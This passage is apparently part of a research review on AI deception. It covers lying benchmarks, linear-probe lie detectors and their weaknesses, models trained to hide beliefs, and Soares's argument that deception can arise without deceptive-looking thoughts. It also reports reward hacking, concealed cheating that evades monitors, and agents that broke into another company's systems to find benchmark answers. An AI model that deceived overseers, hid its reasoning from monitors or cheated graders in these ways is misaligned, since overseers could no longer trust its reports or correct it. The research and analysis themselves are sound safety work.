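Across all eighteen models, the average deception rate was about 25% with only an incentive to deceive and 69% with an instruction to do so. MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro deceived about equally often when instructed to, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro deceived often when it had just the incentive. How often a model lies on request is therefore a poor guide to how often it lies when lying would merely be useful.

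The neutral question rules out ignorance as the cause of false refusals, but not of other false statements, such as a made-up fee. It doesn't show that the model registered the right answer when it wrote the refusal. A model that produces typical refusals whenever its instructions favour them, or one that is playing a stubborn employee, could get the same score as a model that lies.

Eleven models made false claims in at least a fifth of their conversations with the most suspicious customers. On average, these models made false claims in about 38% of conversations at every level of customer trust, although suspicious customers caught 72% of the false claims and trusting customers caught only 32%. A model that tracked what customers believed would have reason to lie less to suspicious ones, so the steady rate is slight evidence that these models did not. But the models could judge a customer's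 trust only from the customer's replies, so they may not have noticed the difference.

### Deception without an obvious motive

KnownLieBench gives models a motive to deceive. Wu and colleagues looked for deception on ordinary prompts that supply no motive, so they had to infer any aim from the pattern of a model's errors. They gave 16 models puzzles made of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres", in random order. Contact passes along a chain, and the model has to say whether the first person can reach the last. The chain is complete in some puzzles and missing one link in others.

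A model that simply finds long puzzles hard should do about equally badly on both kinds. Wu and colleagues therefore measure what they call deceptive intention by comparing the two success rates:

ρ = log [P("yes" | complete chain) / P("no" | broken chain)].

If a model gets 95% of complete chains right but only 40% of broken ones, ρ is log(0.95/0.40), or about 0.87, so the model leans towards completing chains. A score of 0 means no preference. Some models tend to answer "yes" whatever the question, so the researchers also ask whether the first person *cannot* reach the last, and combine the two results to cancel out this tendency.

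A second score measures deceptive behaviour with a follow-up question. After the model answers a puzzle with a broken chain, the researchers ask it about a shorter stretch of the same chain that includes the gap. The score is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. The researchers treat the short answer as the model's belief and the long answer as what it chose to express. A model with a settled false belief would fail both questions, and one that guessed at random would show no consistent preference. The researchers therefore take high values on both scores as strong evidence of deception.

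Both scores rose for most models as the chains got longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Of the models examined closely, most leaned towards completing chains, while o3-mini leaned towards breaking them.

A careless reader would also get high scores on both measures. Someone who loses track among 80 names may assume that the chain is complete, then spot the gap once the puzzle is short. The answer to the short puzzle shows what the model can work out, which may differ from what it believed earlier. One record of written reasoning that Wu and colleagues present as deception reads more like a mistake. In it, Qwen3-235B includes a link that was never in the facts, labels it as given, and says that every step connects.

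Another result counts against the stronger interpretation. Telling two models that the user strongly suspected a path existed pushed the intention score towards completing chains but hardly changed the behaviour score. If the contradictions came from lying for a purpose, a stronger purpose should have produced more of them. The study is better evidence of indifference or shortcuts than of lies, so it is useful to anyone who thinks that systematic falsehood needs no concept of lying.

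### How a linear probe works

Researchers can also look inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a property of the text from those numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

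Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B. They took true sentences, such as one about the blue whale being the largest animal, and put each after two different instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest one. They left out the last five tokens of each sentence, so that it could still have ended truly or falsely, and recorded the model's internal activations at layer 22 of 80. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best separated the two instructions. To score a new reply, the probe averages its scores across the reply's tokens.

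"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" tested its probe on replies that Llama wrote itself. In one scenario, Llama acts as a stock trader that has used inside information and has to report to its manager. In others, it plays a character with a reason to lie, or follows instructions to fail certain test questions on purpose. The probe's AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999, where guessing would give 0.5. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive ones.

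Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that such probes are promising but not yet a robust defence. Their probe often flagged honest replies in the same scenarios, so it may partly detect that a situation involves deception. When they read the model's activations two layers later, the probe missed nearly all the deceptive replies about insider trading. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found that the released code had set the probe's alarm threshold using scores for single tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this cut the catch rate on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

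The probe's training sentences were all true, so it learned to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to be dishonest. Even if the probe scored perfectly, the model could be responding to that difference without representing any particular statement as false.

### Truth, obedience and role-play

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested what probes respond to by having three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. In the simplest version of the test, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the usual assistant prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. On Llama, this lowered the AUROC of their copy of Goldowsky-Dill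 and colleagues' probe from 0.86 to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

Another test separates truthfulness from following instructions. The researchers ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is incorrect but in the right ones. Nearly all the earlier probes gave higher truthfulness scores to false answers that followed the instruction than to true answers that broke it. The copied probe's AUROC was 0.17. In ordinary training data, a dishonest reply usually also breaks a rule, so a probe can learn to detect the broken rule instead of the dishonesty.

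The researchers then trained a new linear probe on simple true and false statements, some of them negated. To separate truth from obedience, they added questions for which the instructions required the wrong answer. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the character test with Llama, whichever prompt preceded the answers, and at least 0.90 on all three models. Its perfect scores on the obedience test are less surprising, since its training data included that distinction by design.

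This is good evidence that something inside these models distinguishes true statements from false ones, even while the model plays a character who believes the false ones. The evidence doesn't distinguish acting from lying, because von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the default assistant's belief as a lie, including what the model says while playing a flat-earther. They chose that definition for safety reasons, since a user may be misled either way. An actor who says "I am the King of Denmark" knows his sentence is false, but the audience doesn't think he is lying.

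### What a probe would find in an indifferent agent

Whether a probe can detect a falsehood depends on what the agent represents. If the office agent always outputs "done" and nothing inside it tracks whether the task is finished, no probe can do better than chance at detecting when "done" is false.

An agent on rung (b), which registers the facts but not the mismatch between them and its message, is a more interesting case. Suppose an agent in the two-box game sometimes names the full box and sometimes the empty one. Let s be 1 if the coin is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and let m be 1 if the agent says "left" and −1 if it says "right". The message is true when s and m are equal. If the agent's internal activity contains s and m but nothing that compares them, a linear probe can only compute

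w₁s + w₂m + b.

To detect false messages, the probe must give positive scores to both kinds of false message and negative scores to both kinds of true message. In the two false messages, s and m have opposite signs, so everything except 2b cancels when their scores are added. The scores of the two true messages also add up to 2b. 2b would therefore have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. So the probe cannot detect that the message disagrees with the coin's location, even though it can detect each of them separately.

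When a linear probe detects falsehood across varied statements, the model has probably compared s and m itself. A more flexible probe could make that comparison, so its success would be weaker evidence about the model. Von Klinski and colleagues' linear probe had to accept a true statement and reject its negation, so it couldn't rely on particular words or facts alone. Its success suggests that large language models are often past rung (b), unlike the simple agents for which the argument works best.

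A model may also represent a statement as false without using that information. For example, a model that is indifferent to truth may have stored the right date but might write a wrong one because it sounds confident, while a probe correctly detects that the written date is wrong. The probe would then have identified a false statement that the model could have recognised, but not a lie. A probe for deceptive intent should not flag the statement, and the lack of a flag would not mean that the statement was true.

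KnownLieBench reports a small pilot that runs into a similar difficulty. The pilot measured how strongly two models' internal activity favoured "yes" over "no" on whether a customer qualified for a benefit. Instructions to deny the claim lowered this measure just before the answer, but not when the customer asked the question. The drop could simply mean that the model was about to say "no". It is more telling that, when the customer asked the question, one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, still distinguished customers who qualified from those who didn't.

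### The shortage of certain lies

Researchers can only measure a lie detector's accuracy if they know which statements are lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives a typical labelling rule, under which a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

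A model's false statement may be a reflex. If developers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, it may do so as a learned response to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

A model's false statement may also be part of a performance. In one widely used test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions about its posture and unblinking gaze, as if it were writing a scene. When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed AI safety researchers.

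The prompt may also have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it maintained that identity even under questioning, but it gave the identity up easily when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. A researcher who assumes that Gemini always believes it is Gemini would label the first case a lie, though it may be a sincere mistake. KnownLieBench depends on a similar assumption, that what a model believes during the neutral question carries over into the conversation. However, a business incentive seems less likely to change what a model believes about a refund than a new identity does.

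All three problems stem from a difference between models and animals. People can guess what an animal wants, usually food, safety or a mate, and then infer what it believes from its actions. A language model's wants and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of them fit the same behaviour.

Smith and colleagues also doubt that all deception must have a common internal sign. A chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way, although nothing in it represents that manoeuvre, because it finds each instance through a fresh search for good moves. The planner in the two-box game similarly chooses a false message by comparing predicted results, so it might contain nothing that a probe trained on other agents' lies could detect. If lying needs no concept of lying, this is the clearest reason lies could be harder to detect.

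### Models with a belief that researchers can check

One reply to the labelling objection is to build better examples. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models of their own. Some, for example, believe the user is a woman but deny having any idea of the user's gender when asked.

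To check the belief, the researchers first kept only replies whose written reasoning showed it. But the models had learned from examples that included such reasoning and might just have been repeating it, so the researchers also gave some of them new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. When a user wanted a sentence about going to the bakery translated into French, a model that believed the user was a woman wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. Models built on Qwen 3.6 acted on their trained belief about the user's gender in 78% of such tasks. Other models, trained to fail English maths questions on purpose, reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

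These are among the best available candidates for lies in the full sense. The models act on a belief in one task and deny it in another, and their reasoning often includes the decision to deny it. However, the models learned this behavior from written examples, so it doesn't show that training with reward would produce the same behavior.

The detectors did much worse on these models than on ones that had only been told to lie. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly judged honest. Random guessing would score 0.50.

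| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge a circularity that is hard to avoid, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. Any such test will therefore leave out lies that no existing method can reveal.

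When Cooney and colleagues instead put the gender secret in an unmodified model's instructions, the first two detectors still did no better than chance, so training isn't the only reason for the low scores. But the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, and it seems to detect something that training obscures. The first two detectors may have failed because denying knowledge of a secret differs too much from misstating a fact.

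### Whether one falsehood leads to others

If training on falsehoods could make a model a liar in the way a person might become one, its dishonesty should spread to other subjects. Researchers tested this in July 2026. They gave 400 blog posts to Qwen 2.5 32B and asked it to argue for each author's gender and commit to an answer. It got 29% wrong. They trained some copies of the model on the arguments that ended in wrong answers and others on those that ended in right ones. In another version, they kept the arguments that had ended in right answers and reversed only the final answer.

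They then tested the copies on unrelated matters, including 90 questions on topics that the Chinese state censors. Training changed the answers, but by almost the same amount whether the training examples were true or false. Four of the trained versions used the government's framing about 14 percentage points less than the original model, regardless of the labels. The result held for a second model, Gemma 3 27B, and for training methods based on a judge's scores or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

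One explanation is that the model didn't register that its wrong answers were wrong. The researchers therefore selected persuasive arguments for false answers about an author's gender, and used a probe to check whether the model's internal activity indicated the actual gender. It did in 74% of cases. Training on just these 34 cases made answers about censored topics somewhat more dishonest but didn't change results on a test of lying under pressure. A larger set might have more effect.

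These results fit the view that a model can learn to make false statements in a narrow setting without drawing on a general concept of lying. The model may still have that concept, since the results show only that this training didn't engage it. Other experiments have found that narrow training on bad behaviour can make a model misbehave widely. The difference may be whether the model represents the training examples as wrongdoing, which it probably doesn't do for a wrong guess about a blogger.

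### How firmly models hold to deceptive answers

A planned lie should persist when the wording changes, because the reason for telling it stays the same. In *Think Before You Lie* (March 2026), Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that deceptive answers often change when the wording does. They gave models dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work, and varied the financial loss from being honest between $1,000 and $100,000. Models recommended the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often when they reasoned first.

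Yuan and colleagues then rephrased the questions, sampled new answers, or added random noise to the models' internal activity. All three changed deceptive answers to honest ones much more often than the reverse. They conclude that deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions of a model's internal space, and that reasoning helps by moving the model out of them.

The model's overall rate of honest answers can explain part of this asymmetry. If a model answered every dilemma at random, honestly 80% of the time, a second attempt would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones. A better test blends the internal states behind two honest answers, or two deceptive ones, and checks whether the blend still produces the same answer. In Gemma 3 12B, blends of honest answers always did, while about 16% of the paths between deceptive answers included a blend that no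 longer produced the deceptive answer. In Qwen 3 4B, a difference appeared only after the researchers added noise.

The written reasoning was also a poor predictor of deceptive answers. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the reasoning with any statement of the final choice removed. It correctly identified about 97% of the cases that ended in honest advice but only 53% of those that ended in deceptive advice, which is no better than chance. Researchers who use written reasoning to label lies could miss many of them if real lies are as hard to detect this way.

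Recommending that someone else keep quiet is different from lying, and a model can give bad advice without believing anything false or trying to mislead anyone. The instability of deceptive answers is what one would expect if many of them came from accidents of wording rather than a settled aim. Not all false statements are this unstable, however. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested made false promises in most runs as long as it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

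## Whether suppressing thoughts of deceiving removes deception

The late o3 checkpoint wrote out its plan to deceive before making its false promise. A developer who can read such plans could penalise them until they stop appearing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that this could leave the deception in place. He wrote it after researchers at large AI companies suggested to him that developers could simply train an AI not to deceive.

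Soares grants that this plan faces two familiar difficulties. Developers may not be able to recognise deceptive planning, in which case they can penalise only the statements it leads to. If they do penalise the planning their tools can read, the AI may learn to plan in ways the tools can't read. *From Hallucination to Scheming* describes some evidence of this from a 2025 experiment, in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor of models' written reasoning in training. The models learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions, and they went on exploiting the reward. But Soares thinks a deeper difficulty would remain even if developers could stop every thought that was recognisably about deceiving someone.

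### Innocent steps to a deceptive result

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI can often reach its goals more easily by deceiving the people who oversee it. This is a fact about its situation, and it stays true whatever the AI thinks about.
2. General problem-solving is good at finding useful facts and exploiting them.
3. Training against deception gives the AI an aversion to thoughts that look deceptive.
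4. Many useful ways of thinking, such as restating a problem in simpler terms, don't look deceptive, and developers can't train them away without crippling the AI.
5. The AI may therefore combine such steps into a plan that deceives its overseers, without ever having a thought that sets off the aversion.

Soares illustrates this with an invented story, which he calls fanciful, about an AI that gets past its overseers' checks by treating them as an ordinary obstacle.

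Suppose the office agent has opened 25 of 40 files, and training has made it avoid any thought about what the grader will believe. It looks through its old reports for ways to save time and finds that reports listing the opened files were sent back for more work more often than short summaries were. So it writes a short summary, and the grader takes this to mean that it reviewed all 40 files. The agent never considered whether the summary would mislead the grader.

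The planner from the two-box game chose the message with the highest expected payoff. With a learned aversion, it would instead choose the message with the highest value of

Σ P(a | m) U(a) − λD(m),

where D(m) is 1 if planning message m involves a thought that looks deceptive and 0 otherwise, and λ is the strength of the aversion. Suppose an honest report earns 2 points on average, an openly planned false report earns 5, and the short summary earns 4. If λ is 10, the false report is worth −5 and the agent sends the summary. Raising λ to 1,000 makes no difference, because the penalty never applies to the summary.

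Unlike the original office agent, which makes false reports because they have earned points, Soares's AI can come to deceive people without ever having been rewarded for it. The office agent may never have had a concept of lying, whereas Soares's AI is a capable reasoner that may once have had the concept but has been trained not to use it. It still benefits as much as before from misleading people, but it can't notice when it is doing so, so the training may have removed a safeguard.

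### Which steps have evidence

Soares published his argument in March 2023, well before companies sold models that reason at length in writing. He expected the thinking of advanced AIs to be much harder to follow than in his story. Today's models often reason in plain English, which lets developers follow their planning more easily than he expected. Baker and colleagues' result suggests that developers can lose this ability by penalizing models for what their written reasoning shows.

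The claim that deceiving can pay has good support, at least for particular tasks such as the self-reports that Zhang and colleagues studied.

Step 2 makes one claim about finding useful facts and another about exploiting them. Soares separates the two in a companion piece, *Truth and Advantage* (2023), where he imagines developers trying to keep an AI from learning that the Earth is round. This is easy while the AI knows little. But as it learns about shadows, maps and trigonometry, it acquires everything it needs to work out the Earth's shape and even its circumference, which Eratosthenes calculated from shadows in Egypt. The developers can't forbid trigonometry without ruining the AI. They also can't rely on catching the belief while it is still weak, because the AI may develop each of the necessary skills gradually on unrelated problems and then may combine them all at once.

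That is a good argument about noticing facts. Soares then claims, in his words "without much defense", that it is hard for similar reasons to stop an AI from exploiting the advantages it knows about. This is much less obvious, since people know of many profitable lies that they never tell. GPT-5.5 made no false claims in KnownLieBench, even when instructed to.

That would not reassure Soares much. He thinks it may be easy to make an AI non-deceptive while it is immature, but that success at this stage is little evidence of how it will behave once it can see the benefits of deception in more abstract ways. He compares this to the pilot who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, whose mother probably taught him not to hurt people. Few people could kill a hundred thousand others one at a time. The comparison supports the idea that an aversion can weaken when an act becomes abstract, but the pilot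 knew that the bomb would kill people, so it doesn't show that someone can fail to recognise what he is doing.

Some evidence suggests that a model can conceal information without thoughts that look deceptive. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines two records of written reasoning in which a model hid information from the user. In one, the model planned a cover story and expressed satisfaction that the deception had worked. In the other, it never mentioned deceiving anyone and described the concealment as offering "a different perspective". A monitor that looks for admissions would miss the concealment in the second record. But the model may have recognised the concealment and described it in favourable terms. Also, nobody had trained it to avoid deceptive thoughts in the way Soares imagines.

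No experiment described so far tests step 5, the claim that harmless steps will combine into deception in an AI with a learned aversion. The argument for that step relies on the story and on a general point about search. Suppose each misleading plan independently has a 1% chance of getting past the aversion. An agent that considers 100 such plans then has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets past, and with 500 plans the chance is over 99%. More capable agents can consider more plans, so they would get past the same aversion more often.

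The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but an aversion that responds to what makes a plan misleading might stop all 500. It also assumes that the agent generates that many misleading plans, which an agent that dislikes deceiving might not do.

#### The charge of unfalsifiability

If success with today's models is weak evidence against the argument, it is fair to ask what would be strong evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues through parables, and that its theory makes no testable predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence. A coworker who brings cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, the paper says, but it is unreasonable to believe this without specific evidence.

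Parts of Barnett and colleagues' complaint apply to *Deep Deceptiveness*, though they were not writing about it. Soares admits that the details of his story are unlikely, but replies that an AI that thought differently would have a different vulnerability. He could give that reply whatever anyone observed. Even a reviewer who counted the post among the most important influences on their views wanted the idea developed "with less reliance on stories".

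The argument does yield predictions, though. Soares expects that researchers could show an AI learning a technique in one field and using it to discover facts in another, and thought that ChatGPT could probably do this already. In a more direct test, researchers would train several models of increasing ability to avoid recognisably deceptive thoughts, then give them new tasks in which misleading a grader is still rewarded. They would count how often the grader ends up with a false belief without any monitor being triggered. If that rate didn't rise with ability, that would be evidence against step 5, at least over the range of abilities tested.

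Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, commenting on a draft, asked why the AI in the story gets around its aversion in such an elaborate way when a far more mundane one would work. Soares thought this was a fair question. A mundane method, like the office agent's shorter summary, would also be easier to look for in an experiment.

Xu also objected that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly hope to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, not merely to penalise deception. Soares replied that researchers at major companies had proposed penalties to him as a plan that might just work. He also expects shallow training in faithful reporting to fail in a similar way, because an AI may understand its workings perfectly well and not care about reporting them.

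### Removing the payoff or understanding the thinking

Soares suggests two ways to solve the problem. One is to make step 1 false by building an AI for which deceiving its overseers never serves any of its goals. However hard it thought about whether to deceive them, it would conclude that it shouldn't.

For a single task, ordinary design can remove the advantage of deceiving. The office agent does better by reporting honestly if checks are frequent enough, and the late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Soares is asking for much more, since deception would have to offer no advantage for any goal the AI pursues along the way, including in situations that nobody foresaw. In *Truth and Advantage*, he considers this as hard as the whole problem of alignment, which is to give an AI the goals its developers intend.

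Soares's other solution leaves deception useful to the AI but prevents its thinking from ever reaching the point of exploiting that. Developers would have to know which ways of thinking the AI has and how it is combining them. Soares suggests that they limit the subjects the AI may think about and have it alert them whenever a new combination of ideas sharply raises its predicted chance of success. A team that understands the AI's psychology would review each case.

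Soares believes that people who call non-deceptive AI an easy goal are really aiming for this, and that they underestimate how well they would need to understand the AI. Smith and colleagues describe a shortage of clear test cases, which supports his view. A reviewer in Soares's scheme would also have to spot deception that doesn't yet look like any known example.

### Whether an aversion can become a value

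In a comment on Soares's post, one reader argued that the AI in the story was bound to fail because it used its intelligence to get its work done but avoided deception only by reflex. An AI that also wanted to be honest, and endorsed that wish on reflection, would apply the same intelligence to honesty. It would search its own plans for ways they might mislead someone, and would be glad to find and fix them.

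This commenter, the optimist in the exchange, explained how punishment might produce such a wish. Someone touches a hot stove while thinking "I am touching the hot stove", and the pain makes that thought unpleasant. The person's brain has learned that wanting to touch the stove makes touching it more likely, so the thought of wanting to touch it becomes unpleasant too, and wanting *not* to touch it becomes appealing. The person now has a preference about their own desires, which is more than a reflex.

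A sceptical commenter replied that deceiving someone is much less like touching a stove than it seems, because a stove is easy to recognise and deception takes many forms. Training would punish the few forms that developers had managed to describe, and the AI would have to work out what the punished cases had in common. It might instead conclude that the punishments were obstacles to its work and look for ways around them. The sceptic added that small errors matter more with deception than with most concepts. Little happens if an AI misclassifies a few poems, but a capable AI with a slightly odd idea of deception could do harm in the cases it misclassifies.

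The optimist saw no reason why an agent's aim of getting its work done must override its aim of misleading nobody. Suppose an agent has ten hours, spends A hours on its work and B hours making sure that its reports mislead nobody, and values the result at log A + log B. Maximising this sum is the same as maximising A × B, so the agent does best by giving five hours to each (5 × 5 = 25, against 9 × 1 = 9). It would never drop either aim, because the product would then be zero. An agent can therefore have two competing aims and keep both after reflecting on them. This shows only that such agents are possible, and the optimist did not claim to know that punishing deception would produce one.

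The optimist also conceded that if punishment makes deception unpleasant to think about, it also makes it unpleasant for an agent to ask whether its own plan is deceptive. The agent might then skip this check, which its developers hoped to teach it, much as people avoid asking how their plans might fail. The optimist suggested rewarding the agent for acting well instead. The stove comparison assumes a brain-like learning process, so it is uncertain how much of this exchange applies to language models.

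### An agent that checks for misleading results

Another proposal is to give the AI an aversion to misleading results, however it arrives at them. What developers want, after all, is for people not to be deceived, and an absence of deceptive thoughts is only a stand-in for that. In the planner's formula, this means replacing D(m) with F(m), the agent's own estimate of the probability that message m will leave the receiver with a false belief:

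Σ P(a | m) U(a) − λF(m).

Suppose the office agent predicts a 90% chance that its short summary will make the grader think it opened all 40 files. If λ is 10, the summary is worth 4 − (10 × 0.9) = −5. An honest report that misleads nobody is still worth 2, so the agent sends that one. The penalty applies even though the idea for the summary came from an innocent attempt to save time.

To calculate F(m), the agent has to predict what the grader will believe, compare that with the facts, and connect the difference to its own message. When the message is a false statement, doing this amounts to having the concept of lying. Under this proposal, an honest agent therefore needs the concept that suppression would keep it from using. *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) similarly warns that language models may hide penalised thoughts instead of giving up the deception, and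 argues that training should shape how a model evaluates its own actions.

The agent's estimate of how misleading a message is can be wrong, however, and a thorough search for high-scoring messages will tend to find ones that are more misleading than the agent estimates. A supporter of the proposal answered that an agent truly averse to deception would treat such errors as faults to repair. The supporter compared such an agent to people in business who refuse to break certain rules. Before letting a computer search for a profitable plan and hiring contractors to carry it out, they would want to check that the plan didn't have the contractors break those rules for them. Another reader objected that making an AI care this thoroughly about anything is the hard part of alignment, and that avoiding deception may be no easier to instil than any other goal. The supporter thought this goal might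 be simple enough for careful early training to instil, but wasn't sure.

Checking results has worked in a much simpler system. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast the simulated organisms he was studying replicated. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test, stop replicating during it and start again afterwards. When he made the test harder to recognise, they began replicating faster at random, which let some of them pass. These organisms had no thoughts to suppress, so the case isn't evidence about how a reasoner combines ideas, but it does show that a behaviour can survive a filter while it still brings an advantage. Ofria solved the problem by watching the organisms in their normal environment and removing any that began to replicate faster than their ancestors.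 A computer can measure replication directly, whereas a misled grader may not discover the deception until the harm is done, if at all.

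## Whether honesty has to be trained in directly

Ofria's organisms had no concept of the test they were cheating, and he stopped the cheating by changing which organisms survived. People who accept that an agent can lie without a concept of lying often conclude that developers must train honesty into it directly.

1. Reward can lead an agent to make false statements even though nobody taught it to lie and it has no concept of lying.
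2. So an agent won't become honest just because its developers leave lying out of its training.
3. So developers have to make honesty itself a target of training.

Step 2 follows from step 1, but step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. A learning rule that needs no concept of lying needs no concept of honesty either, and Calvano and colleagues' sender learned from payoffs alone to tell the truth. Developers could also rely on the honest habits that language models pick up from human text, or stop training agents on reward.

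Step 3 is also unclear about what developers should train. An office agent on rung (a) has no belief about its task to report. Rewarding true reports might lead it to start keeping track of its tasks, but the rewards can't make it more honest until it does.

### Changing the payoffs

In the earlier example, the office agent does better by reporting honestly if checks catch more than 40% of its false reports. A developer who relies on this doesn't need to know what the agent believes, or even to define honesty. But the calculation assumes that all false reports are equally easy to catch. If they aren't, a penalty can teach the agent to prefer the ones that are harder to catch.

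In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) works out when this happens. In his model, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that the task can't be solved. Cheating earns 1 point, or nothing if a monitor detects it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. The effort of cheating subtracts 0.05 points, and concealing it subtracts another 0.05. On average, open cheating earns 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05, and concealed cheating earns 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.6.

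Honest work takes effort worth 0.2, so it earns 0.8 on a task the agent can solve. On an unsolvable task it earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is a probability w that the task is unsolvable, honest work earns 0.8(1 − w) on average, which is less than the 0.6 from concealed cheating when w is above 0.25. With this penalty, the agent therefore works honestly on tasks it is more than 75% sure it can solve, and cheats and conceals it on the rest. The monitor would have to detect more than 90% of concealed cheating to eliminate it on tasks the agent knows are unsolvable.

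The penalty can seem to work for a while, because concealed cheating may be rare at first. In Hochberg's model, the time concealed cheating takes to overtake open cheating grows only with the logarithm of its initial rarity. If there is one concealed case for every 1,000 open ones at the start, instead of one for every 100, overtaking takes only 50% longer.

Hochberg considers two other ways to change the payoffs. A developer can remove the reward for all cheating, for instance by repairing the flaw that the agent exploits. The agent then gains nothing by concealing its cheating, but developers can repair only the flaws they know about. A developer can also reward the agent for reporting that a task can't be solved, much as some tests could give credit for "I don't know". Suppose such a report earns 0.7 points, or nothing if a check shows that the task was solvable. The agent's best choice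 then depends on how many reports the developer checks.

| Share of reports checked | The agent's best choice as w rises |
|---|---|
| None | Honest work up to w = 0.125, then a report |
| 19% | Honest work up to w = 0.25, then a report |
| 50% | Honest work up to w = 0.25, concealed cheating up to about w = 0.71, then a report |

If there are too few checks, the agent gives up on tasks it could probably solve. If there are too many, it goes back to concealed cheating, because an agent that is unsure whether a task is solvable risks losing its reward even if it reports sincerely.

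A recent incident fits the prediction that agents cheat most where honest work seems hopeless. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and searched for the answers. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. This is only suggestive, because agents might discuss hard tasks more in any case. According to Hochberg, OpenAI is expanding its graders to also reward models for correctly identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

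Experiments with models that write code show that a penalty can either reduce cheating or hide it. *HACKTRACE* (2026) used cheating detectors to apply penalties during training. Without a penalty, 95.9% of Qwen3-14B's programs that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. With a heavy penalty from a detector based on the model's internal states, 4.0% did. Weak penalties did not suppress cheating. When the penalty came from a detector based on the programs' wording, cheating returned to 46% of passing programs, and that detector missed nearly all of it. A detector based on internal states that was not used in training still flagged 96% of the cheating.

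When detected cheating falls, models may be cheating less or hiding it better. In July 2026, all five leading models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In November, *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) described a study of how a change in training can discourage cheating. By December, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were reportedly far less likely to cheat on complex tasks (Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

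The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the July test, reviews records of its capability tests by hand. It says only that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published results.

### Relying on honesty learned from human text

Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and people usually write what they believe. A model that has read a lot about lying may also be able to recognise it in situations its developers never thought of, which a penalty for particular false reports doesn't teach it to do.

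But the same text contains lies, flattery and sales talk. People wrote it to achieve things, and a model that imitates them may imitate their methods too. Later training can also weaken honest habits, as training on human feedback seems to have done in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

A model may also be honest only in some situations. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that an agent that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to respect safety rules only during alignment training. It might then explain a rule correctly when asked but break it while working. Testing such a model in conversation would give a misleading picture of how honestly it reports on its own work.

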